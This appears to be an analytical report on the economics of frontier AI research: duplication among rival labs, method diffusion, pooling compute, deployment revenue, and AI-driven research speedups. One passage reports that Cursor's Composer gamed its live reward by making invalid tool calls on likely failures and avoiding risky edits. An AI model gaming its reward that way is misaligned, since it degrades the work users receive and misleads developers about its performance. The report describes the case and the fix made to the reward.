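Repeating a rival's research can also correct it. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing training compute between model size and training data, which favored larger models. DeepMind studied the same question and concluded in 2022 that labs were using too little data. Its Chinchilla model, a quarter of the size of its earlier Gopher, was trained on about four times as much text with roughly the same compute and performed better. Other developers then trained smaller models on more data.

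DeepMind's study kept other labs from making their models larger than necessary, though it might have looked like duplication because OpenAI had already answered the same question. A single project that had accepted OpenAI's answer might have kept making its models too large.

Labs have also benefited from one another's methods. OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's transformer, and its competitors adopted the reasoning methods o1 popularized. Moonshot was able to use DeepSeek's design and spend its own research budget on other parts of training. Counting only the largest lab's work would therefore leave out research at other labs that contributed to the frontier.

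Such examples don't show how often variety among labs is useful, because people remember the methods that spread and forget the experiments that repeated a known result. But they make the worst case of 28% implausible, since it would require the four smaller labs to have found nothing useful that the largest one lacked.

### How fast methods spread

The cost of duplication depends partly on how long a lab can keep a discovery to itself. Denain and Wu list ways ideas get out. Researchers publish papers and spread rumors, competitors study how a new model behaves, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for a rival to reproduce it.

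People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. FutureSearch reports that senior Google researchers Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le are the founding team of Discovery Loop, a lab launched in August 2026 that gets at least its initial compute from Google Cloud. Employees may not be able to take code or data, but they remember which approaches failed, which labs rarely publish.

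Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

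Labs try to make such copying harder. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Other labs could see how well the model performed, but they had to figure out how to train one themselves.

Distillation and recruitment help explain how labs with far less compute than the leaders stay competitive. On December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated that gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

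A gap of three months suggests that most advances become available to competitors quickly. But the gap is measured by benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the followers borrowed methods, trained on the leaders' outputs or did the research themselves. It also covers only released models, and a lab may use a discovery internally for months before releasing a model based on it.

When a discovery spreads quickly, rival labs avoid some duplicate work, but not what they did before they learned of it. Suppose a discovery takes $10 billion of research and copying it takes each lab $1 billion. Five labs working in isolation would spend $50 billion in total. If one lab makes the discovery before the others start, the total is $14 billion, close to the $10 billion a single pooled project would spend. If the other four have each spent $5 billion before they hear of the discovery and copy it,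 the total is $34 billion. With reasoning models, labs that started work before o1 were probably closer to the $34 billion case, and labs that started afterwards were closer to the $14 billion case.

Copying also weakens the incentive to make discoveries. A lab will expect to earn less from a new method if rivals can catch up within three months than if it can keep its lead for years. It may still invest if even a short lead attracts customers, as seems to happen in AI.

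### Competition or one pooled project

The main argument for rivalry is that it makes labs spend more and work faster. A lab without competitors could delay a costly training run or keep selling an old model. With competitors, it risks losing customers and staff, so it raises more money and releases improvements sooner.

Competition leads to more useful research if the increase in spending outweighs the duplication:

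total rival research × useful share > research that a pooled project would pay for

If 60% of the rivals' research is useful, competition produces more useful research than a pooled project as long as it makes total research at least 1.7 times as large. In the worst case, where only 28% is useful, total research would have to be about 3.5 times as large. This comparison ignores the benefits of larger experiments, which favor the pooled project, and the benefits of independent judgment, which favor the rivals.

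When chips are scarce, labs that compete for them push up the price, as Google's rent for SpaceX's chips suggests, so extra spending doesn't always buy extra research. Competition then increases total research only if higher prices lead chipmakers to produce more or if the labs take chips from other users. Chipmakers need time to expand, so in the short run rivalry should increase research less than the growth in the labs' spending implies.

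The case for pooling compute is that some research requires a lot of it in one place. If five labs have one unit of compute each, none of them can run an experiment that needs five. Lee notes that larger data centers let labs run larger experiments and more of them.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that consolidating compute under a project led by the US government would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before and probably bring the growth in training compute forward by about a year. The full scenario, which adds Apollo-scale spending and help with power supplies, would bring it forward by about two years.

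The more recent chip counts give a similar result. At the end of 2025, the five developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute grew 3.2- to 4.5-fold that year, so the five developers' pooled compute would have been 10 to 13 months ahead of OpenAI's. The merger would provide that gain only once, because afterward the project's compute could grow no faster than it could obtain new chips.

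A year's lead in compute does not give a lab a year's lead in capabilities. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a lab with 3.5 times as much compute works about 1.9 times as fast, or about 1.6 times as fast with the Stockfish exponent. But these figures compare the pool with a lab that learns nothing from the other four. If the labs already shared every result and never repeated an experiment, a merger would bring no gain in this model, so the true gain should be between zero and these estimates.

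Practical problems would reduce it further. Berg and Ho point out that labs scale up through a series of experiments and derisking runs, which take time however many chips are available. They suggest this may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected. It would also be difficult to combine the pool's Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium chips, located at many sites, in a single training run.

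Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a central project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. It says it is unclear whether the speedup from pooled compute would outweigh these drawbacks. It also says some racing could continue between teams inside the project.

A pooled AI project could still pursue several approaches, with teams sharing their failures so that nobody repeated them by accident. The original Manhattan Project developed both uranium and plutonium bombs and tried several ways of enriching uranium. *The Strategy of Parallel Approaches in Projects with Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) uses it to discuss developing different solutions side by side and choosing once enough information is available.

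The disagreement is therefore largely about management. Supporters of pooling have to assume that the leaders of a single project would keep funding approaches they personally doubted. DeepMind's correction of OpenAI's training rules is a reason to question that. Supporters of rivalry have to assume that separate companies pursue different approaches, which Dasgupta and Stiglitz's result on risk-taking gives us reason to question.

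### Evidence that could settle the question

Joint failures would be one of the best indicators of how much labs' attempts overlap. In the earlier example, three labs with independent 30% chances all fail 34% of the time, while three labs trying the same thing all fail 70% of the time. If outsiders knew which problems several labs had tackled and how often each lab succeeded, they could compare how often all the labs failed with the rate expected from independent attempts. The comparison would have to allow for difficulty, because some problems are hard for every lab.

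Project start dates would help separate parallel discovery from copying. If four labs had been training reasoning models before September 2024, much of their early work probably overlapped. If they started after seeing o1, they mainly paid the lower cost of following. Release dates can't show which happened, but internal project records could.

An auditor with access to the job records that Dean and Larsen propose could measure the overlap directly by counting how many large experiments at different labs tested the same idea, without revealing the results to competitors. The strongest evidence of waste would be experiments that repeated what had already failed at another lab, though a repeat that overturned the other lab's conclusion would be evidence of value.

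Transfers of compute between labs offer a rough test of whether pooling it helps. If it does, Anthropic's research should have sped up by more than SpaceXAI's slowed down when Anthropic began renting Colossus 1. The result would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic may be using the chips to serve customers, and SpaceX was adding new chips elsewhere at the same time.

Google's 2023 merger of its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, is a more relevant case. Google could compare how often the two labs ran the same experiments before the merger with how often teams in the combined lab do so now. Public benchmark scores can't show whether the merger reduced duplicated work, because Google was also increasing its compute and changing its priorities.

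Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and inference, and how quickly their methods are becoming more efficient. Those figures would improve estimates of the return to research, but estimating λ separately also requires research effort to change at a different pace from progress. A lab that suddenly lost or gained a large share of its research compute would provide better evidence than another year of steady growth.

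## How spending on deployment feeds back into research

The research share leaves out the chips that serve customers, though spending on them also affects research. Customers bring in money and feedback, and serving them gives the lab a large stock of chips that it could later use for research. However, serving customers also takes up chips that researchers want now, so the overall effect could either help or hurt research.

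### Revenue

Subtracting a lab's whole compute bill from its revenue shows whether customers pay enough to cover research as well as their own use. The result doesn't depend on how the lab divides its compute between the two.

| Lab and period | Revenue | Compute bill | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | −$3.2 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $7.4 billion | −$2.8 billion |
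| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | about $7 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | about $7 billion |

In 2025, neither lab's customers paid enough to cover its compute, so investors had to pay the rest, along with the labs' other costs. OpenAI's customers still helped fund research. If serving them cost about $8 billion in compute, their payments left $5 billion toward a research bill of about $8 billion, before salaries and other costs.

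In 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute costs by billions of dollars. Mowshowitz reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year, so revenue seems to have covered the other costs too. This is good evidence that revenue can pay for frontier research, although it comes from one lab in one year.

The effect on investors is harder to measure. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in May 2026 that the company had raised $75 billion since he joined two years earlier, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. In that time, its annualized revenue grew from about $250 million to more than $30 billion. That growth probably attracted much of the money, but investors also fund labs with few customers, such as Z.ai.

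Research that depends on revenue from customers is vulnerable if they leave. Kahn points out that Anthropic has to pay for the compute it has ordered, while its customers can leave at any time. If revenue had been 42% lower in the third quarter, compute bills would have used up all of it. Anthropic could draw on its $131 billion of cash for a while, but eventually it would have to cut something, and research is tempting to cut because it brings in no money right away.

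Even where revenue clearly pays for research, the cost of serving customers doesn't belong in the research total. Suppose a lab makes $1 billion in profit from serving customers and spends it on research compute the next year. That year's research total already includes the $1 billion, so adding the cost of serving would count serving's contribution to research twice.

### Moving chips between serving and research

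In a 2025 account that Atlas Cloud republished, DeepSeek says that all its inference servers answer users at the daytime peak, and that it moves some of them to research and training at night. Over 24 hours in February 2025, the service used 278 servers at its peak and about 227 on average, with eight chips in each. That left up to 18% of the servers' time free for other work, equivalent to 410 more research chips running around the clock.

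At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the idle chip time at night was worth about $20,000 a day. Because this time comes in separate blocks, it suits small experiments and data generation better than a months-long training run. A lab with customers all over the world should have steadier demand and fewer idle chips at night.

Anthropic reallocates chips more deliberately. In the podcast episode Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), Rao describes daily meetings to divide compute among model development, internal use and customers (transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*). He says Anthropic can change the split at fairly short notice, but that there is "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if customers become harder to serve. He doesn't say how high that level is.

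If a lab doesn't reserve a minimum number of chips for research, researchers could lose chips to customers in a busy month, just when the lab had planned a large experiment. Chips bought for serving become available for research only if customer demand is lower than the lab expected or the lab turns some customers away.

Moving work between chips also takes a lot of engineering. Rao says it took Anthropic years to build the software that lets it use Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips for any purpose. A lab without such software might have spare chips that its researchers can't use.

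Some engineering done to serve customers also helps research directly. A model that needs less compute to answer customers also takes less compute to train by reinforcement learning. Rao says Anthropic can sometimes serve a new model several times more efficiently than the previous one. If a lab uses a third of its research compute to run models, for example, halving the compute needed for inference would save a sixth of the total.

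Labs reassign chips, but no one has published a figure for how much research compute they gain or lose over a year. DeepSeek's 18% is an upper limit for one small fleet on one day.

### Learning from users

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has published some of the clearest measurements of how user feedback improves a model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on the model's live conversations with users. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and converts users' reactions, such as whether they keep the model's code, into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs tests to check that nothing important got worse, and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

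Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. The code that Composer 1.5 wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Response times fell by 10.3%. These improvements are small, and the metrics measure how well the model suits Cursor's users rather than what it can do at its best.

An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. ZenML reports that training on which suggestions users accepted led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The training reduced unwanted suggestions, which makes the model more pleasant to use but not much more capable.

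Live feedback can also train a model to exploit flaws in how its rewards are calculated. Cursor used to discard sessions in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the reward calculation, and they argue that such exploits are easier to notice with real users than in simulated tasks.

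Most of Composer's ability comes from sources other than customer feedback. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents. Cursor built it by training Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, whose weights anyone can download, on more code and then using reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's product. Customer feedback may have contributed the last few percent, but Cursor still had to start from another company's expensive general model.

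The benefit of more feedback probably also declines quickly. Cursor can update its model with a few hours of traffic. OpenAI probably has enough ordinary conversations from ChatGPT's huge audience, so the next dollar it spends on serving users should add very little useful data. Feedback on long, difficult tasks is scarcer and may be worth more.

### Models that do research

A lab can also use its models as researchers, having them write code and run experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers. Labs give up a lot of revenue to do this. Rao says the compute Anthropic's employees use to run its models could instead serve billions of dollars' worth of customers.

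That is plausible given Anthropic's other figures. AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. If that share held throughout the third quarter, and research used as much as $7.3 billion of compute, AI-driven research used about $0.9 billion. At a serving margin of 85%, Anthropic could have earned nearly $6 billion by using that compute to serve customers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it.

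Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. But humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

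These measures probably overstate the gain in research. More code isn't always more progress, and Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase exaggerates the effect on productivity. People also overestimate how much AI helps them. Early in the year, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, but the workers reported only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

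Experiments should be more reliable than surveys, but they have become hard to run. In a trial by METR (2026), 57 programmers submitted tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among programmers who had taken part in an earlier study, and 4% less among new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but they are probably too low, because 30–50% of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial began in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

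### Anthropic's measured speedup

The best evidence on results rather than activity comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

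According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before, and other causes would add the rest.

Lorica reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The speedup may instead reflect a single jump caused by one unusually good model, Mythos Preview. Zinner notes that Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested this.

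A doubling is consistent with much larger gains on individual tasks. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*).

If two-thirds of the work becomes four times as fast, the whole process becomes twice as fast. Even if that part took no time, the whole process would be only three times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

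People disagree about how far the speedup can go. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes METR's finding that neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns seem likely to stop further acceleration. Code review may not be a bottleneck if models can take over more of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes coding agents speeding up the company's research, but finds their performance uneven. If experiments need a lot of compute, faster programmers will eventually spend most of their time waiting for chips.

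Anthropic treats the effect as large. It wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Meeting the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI rather than more compute. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

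Anthropic's research compute already includes the inference its researchers use. The effect of that inference is therefore a reason to expect more progress from each research dollar, but not a reason to count the chips that serve customers as research. Those chips matter here mainly because the lab could move them to research when an hour of a model's work is worth more to it than the revenue from serving customers.

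### Orders that pay for better chips

Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so large orders from any customer can make chips cheaper for labs that buy them for research. Suppose a new generation costs $3 billion to design. If the chipmaker sells 300,000 chips, it has to recover $10,000 of that cost from each one. If it sells 3 million, it has to recover only $1,000 from each.

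Large customers can also influence what chipmakers build. Rao says Anthropic works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design team, to shape future versions of Trainium. Podcast Digest reports that in April 2026 Anthropic signed deals for 5 GW of Google's TPUs starting in 2027 and up to 5 GW of Trainium. Orders of that size give suppliers a strong reason to expand their factories, but we would need the chipmakers' internal records to know which projects they wouldn't have started otherwise.

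The possible benefit to research is large. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a fixed research budget would buy 2.2 times as much compute after three years. But chips were improving before the current boom, when AI companies ordered far fewer of them, so demand from today's customers can't explain the whole 30%. The effect of demand on chip supply is plausible and probably important, but nobody has measured it.

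Chips designed mainly for serving models could help research less than general-purpose chips. This is less of a concern as reinforcement learning and AI-driven research become more common, because both use a lot of inference.

### Competition for scarce chips

New chip factories take years to build, and until they open, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, and said the most likely cause was growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab with a fixed research budget would get 23% less compute if it paid the higher price for all of it. The price increase cancels out about a year of the usual improvement in cost-effectiveness.

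Most labs didn't face the full price increase right away, because they rent much of their compute on multi-year contracts. But when a lab quadruples its compute in a year, three-quarters of the total is new, so old contracts protect only a small part of its budget unless it agreed on prices for the new capacity in advance. Anthropic had to buy about $5 billion of costlier short-term compute in the third quarter. Forlini reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX alone could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

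Labs can also ration compute instead of paying more. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar says that when Anthropic runs short, it can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that the company introduced usage limits that frustrated many customers. Podcast Digest interprets such limits as a decision to protect research. This fits Rao's account of a minimum for model development, although Rao doesn't make the connection himself.

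At Anthropic, customers seem to have borne at least part of the chip shortage. At OpenAI, researchers also bore some of it when the company gave up video generation. Neither case shows how much more research the labs would have done if they had served fewer people, since they would have had less money but more chips for each dollar.

The labs also compete for computing power with the companies they rent it from. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. A cloud provider that wants more chips for search or advertising could therefore leave an outside lab with fewer, even if the lab is willing to pay.

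### Spending outside the frontier developers

Most of these effects are weaker for AI chips that frontier developers don't use. The table separates chips that run advertising and recommendations at Google and Meta, which have their own frontier labs, from chips that other companies use.

| Effect on research | Serving at frontier developers | Advertising systems at Google and Meta | Other companies' AI |
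|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Documented | Can pay for their own labs | Weak, mostly through investments in labs |
| Reassigning chips | Documented, but total unknown | Possible within the company | Only if a lab rents the chips |
| Usage data | Small measured gains | Little use for general models | Useful mainly to model developers |
| Models doing research | Measured, with wide uncertainty | None | Only where the work is AI research |
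| Better chip supply | Plausible but unmeasured | Plausible but unmeasured | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Competition for chips | Higher prices documented | Also adds to demand | Also adds to demand |

Advertising supports Meta's AI research mainly through revenue, which pays for the chips in its lab. Most of that advertising business predates the AI boom, so the cost of new AI chips for advertising could count as indirect support for research only because of the profit those chips add. Meta doesn't report that profit separately.

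Google and Meta could also move chips from advertising to their labs. Assuming a one-quarter deployment lag, they had about 2.6 million H100e in use outside those labs at the end of 2025, including some that Google rented to Anthropic. Moving a tenth of these chips to research would have raised the five frontier developers' combined research compute by about 8%, if research took 53% of compute at all five, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic together. Google and Meta would have lost some advertising or cloud revenue, so they might not make such a transfer.

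The data from advertising systems is much less useful. A click shows that a person liked a post or wanted a pair of shoes, but it provides little information about how to write a program or prove a theorem. Running these systems doesn't supply research labor either, although engineers who work on them may discover more efficient ways to train large models.

When a bank or a hospital rents AI chips, it affects frontier research mainly through the price and supply of chips. Its demand makes chips more expensive for researchers, possibly within months. It also gives chipmakers a reason to make more chips, but that takes years and depends on chipmakers believing that the demand will last.

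## Whether spending totals overstate the acceleration

A spending total gives the wrong growth rate for research only if the frontier research share changes. Over any period,

growth of research = change in the share × growth of the total

Each term is the later value divided by the earlier one, so the change in a constant share is 1.

The rule also works for compute. The share is then a lab's part of the world's compute times the research part of that lab's compute. Only OpenAI has enough published figures to try this for 2025. Its compute grew about 4.5-fold that year by Epoch AI's main estimate. The world's compute tripled, so OpenAI's part of it grew by a factor of 1.5. Meanwhile, research fell from 74% of OpenAI's compute spending to 50–60%, a change of 0.68 to 0.81:

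3 × 1.5 × (0.68 to 0.81) = 3.1 to 3.6

OpenAI's research compute therefore grew about as fast as the world's compute, or slightly faster, because OpenAI's rising share of the world's compute offset the falling share it spent on research. If OpenAI's total compute grew only 3.2-fold, as estimated from cloud bills, then its research compute grew 2.2- to 2.6-fold, and the world total overstates that growth.

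### Growth in spending and compute

The table compares yearly growth in the main measures. The periods differ, and a calendar year of spending isn't the same as a stock of chips at the end of the year.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, five hyperscalers | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7× |
| Capex, four largest spenders | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.84× |
| Capex, those four plus Oracle and SpaceX | Start of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | about 2× |
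| World's stock of AI compute | 2025 | 3× |
| OpenAI's compute | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4× |
| Anthropic's compute | 2025 | 5.7× |
| OpenAI's research spending | 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | about 4× |

The Anthropic compute figure is the least certain. Epoch AI used spending to estimate that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and electrical power to estimate that it had 1.19 million a year later. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the true growth could be anywhere from 3.4-fold to more than ninefold.

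Capex growth has understated compute growth at the two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. That turns 1.7-fold growth in spending into 2.2-fold growth in the compute it buys. But the compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times as much as in 2024, according to Epoch AI, perhaps because a larger share of capex went to AI chips. The world's total stock of compute tripled, because those additions were large relative to the stock at the start of the year. The two labs also took a growing share of that total.

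Measuring compute in H100e may understate the growth in what researchers can do with their chips, because research also involves running models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Research spending probably grew faster than capex in 2026. Capex at the four largest spenders should rise by about 80% this year. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its research spending would grow by less than 80% only if research fell from roughly half of its compute spending to less than about 29%. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending, excluding what it spent serving paying customers, was already more than twice its 2025 research total, even at a serving margin of 75%.

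Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. Anthropic's compute could then grow faster than its spending for a while.

### Is growth itself speeding up?

Spending totals are misleading about acceleration because they can grow fast without their growth rate rising. Klein finds that six companies' quarterly capex has grown sevenfold since the end of 2022 and threefold since the start of 2025. Those figures imply growth of about 50% a year between those dates and 90–110% a year since.

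Compute has not shown the same acceleration. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If that rate continues through the end of 2026, chipmakers will add about 33 million H100 equivalents that year to a stock of 20 million. The stock would grow 2.7-fold, slightly less than in 2025.

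Growth in OpenAI's power capacity looks steady as well. Capacity tripled in 2024 and grew slightly more than threefold in 2025, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that imply 2.5- to 3-fold growth in 2026. So the pace of capex growth roughly doubled while the pace of compute growth stayed about the same. Higher prices for memory and other components explain part of the difference. Spending on sites that haven't opened yet may explain some of the rest, in which case some of the acceleration in compute is still to come.

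Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret. Its compute bill was $433 million in 2023, according to You, and grew nearly sixfold to about $2.5 billion in 2024. It then grew about threefold in 2025. If spending in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the bill for the year will be about $29 billion, roughly four times the 2025 figure. That would be faster growth than in 2025 but slower than in 2024.

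### The limit on the labs' rising share

A lab can't outgrow the world's supply of compute forever. In Epoch AI's example, where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year against the world's threefold, their share grows by a third each year:

| Years from the start | Labs' compute, if the world starts with 100 units | World's compute | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
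| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% |

The labs' share of the world's chips would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. In the sixth year, the labs would need more chips than exist. Before then, the two growth rates have to converge, either because the labs' chip use grows more slowly or because the world's stock grows faster.

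The starting point is realistic, since the two labs had about 18% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. But the assumed pace may be too slow. By Epoch AI's later estimates, the labs' combined compute grew almost fivefold in 2025, and at that pace they would reach the limit in about three and a half years. They would reach it sooner if Google's, Meta's and SpaceX's labs expanded at the same time.

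Raising growth in the world's compute to fourfold a year would be very expensive. In 2025, capex grew 1.7-fold while compute grew threefold. If that ratio held, capex would have to grow about 2.3-fold every year for compute to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would pass $5 trillion in 2029, or nearly 5% of today's world economy. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

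Even the current pace of spending strains the companies that pay for it. In June, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' cash capex was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep increasing capex.

For now, the labs don't seem short of money to increase their share. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of the year. Lenders are also willing to provide money. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom or Google supports most of that debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5%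 interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

OpenAI's plans suggest a modest slowdown. The company expects its power capacity to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from about threefold.

The share of compute that labs use for research could also fall before they run out of chips to take from others. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. This gap makes it more profitable to move chips from research to serving customers. If a lab's total compute tripled while research's share fell from 60% to 40%, its research compute would only double.

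### From compute to capability

A common assumption is that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that each multiplication of compute by a given factor adds the same number of points. If compute quadruples every year, capability then rises in a straight line. Suppose a forecaster believes that the labs have five times as much research compute as they really do. The labs will reach the assumed amount once they have grown fivefold, so the forecast is early by

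delay = log(overcount) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log 5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.2 years

A fivefold error sounds enormous, but while compute grows this fast it moves every milestone by only 14 months. The delay is longer when growth is slower:

| Yearly growth in compute | Fivefold overcount | Tenfold overcount |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 3× | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.2× | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
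| 1.3× | 6.1 years | 8.8 years |

The delay is fixed whenever capability depends only on compute and compute grows at a steady rate, whatever the shape of the curve relating the two. If the curve is logarithmic, the error in capability points is also constant.

Many forecasts avoid even this delay because a forecaster who fits the curve to past scores has inflated the past and future figures by the same factor, so the error cancels out. A changing share causes a bigger problem. If total compute triples each year but research compute only doubles, capability under logarithmic returns improves 63% as fast as total compute would suggest (log 2 ÷ log 3), and the forecast becomes less accurate every year.

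There is some evidence that a big increase in compute produces only a moderate increase in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) says he had thought that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might lead to a burst of progress in 2025. By August he saw somewhat faster progress than before but no very large jumps. This evidence covers only one year and mostly concerns software tasks.

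One objection to the logarithmic assumption is that capability has no natural unit. Benchmark scores can rank models without measuring how much better one is than another, and a different scoring scale could turn a straight line into a curve. A few extra points might also matter more than the previous 20, for example if they make a coding agent reliable enough to use unsupervised. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed such a threshold in late 2025, just before Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly.

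Another objection is that compute isn't the only input, as GPT-5's smaller training run showed. Research compute helps labs find better methods, but so do researchers' ideas and what the labs learn from each other.

### Comparing the trends

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. Earlier estimates, including METR's January 2026 update, gave slower growth.

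| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt | Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3× |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
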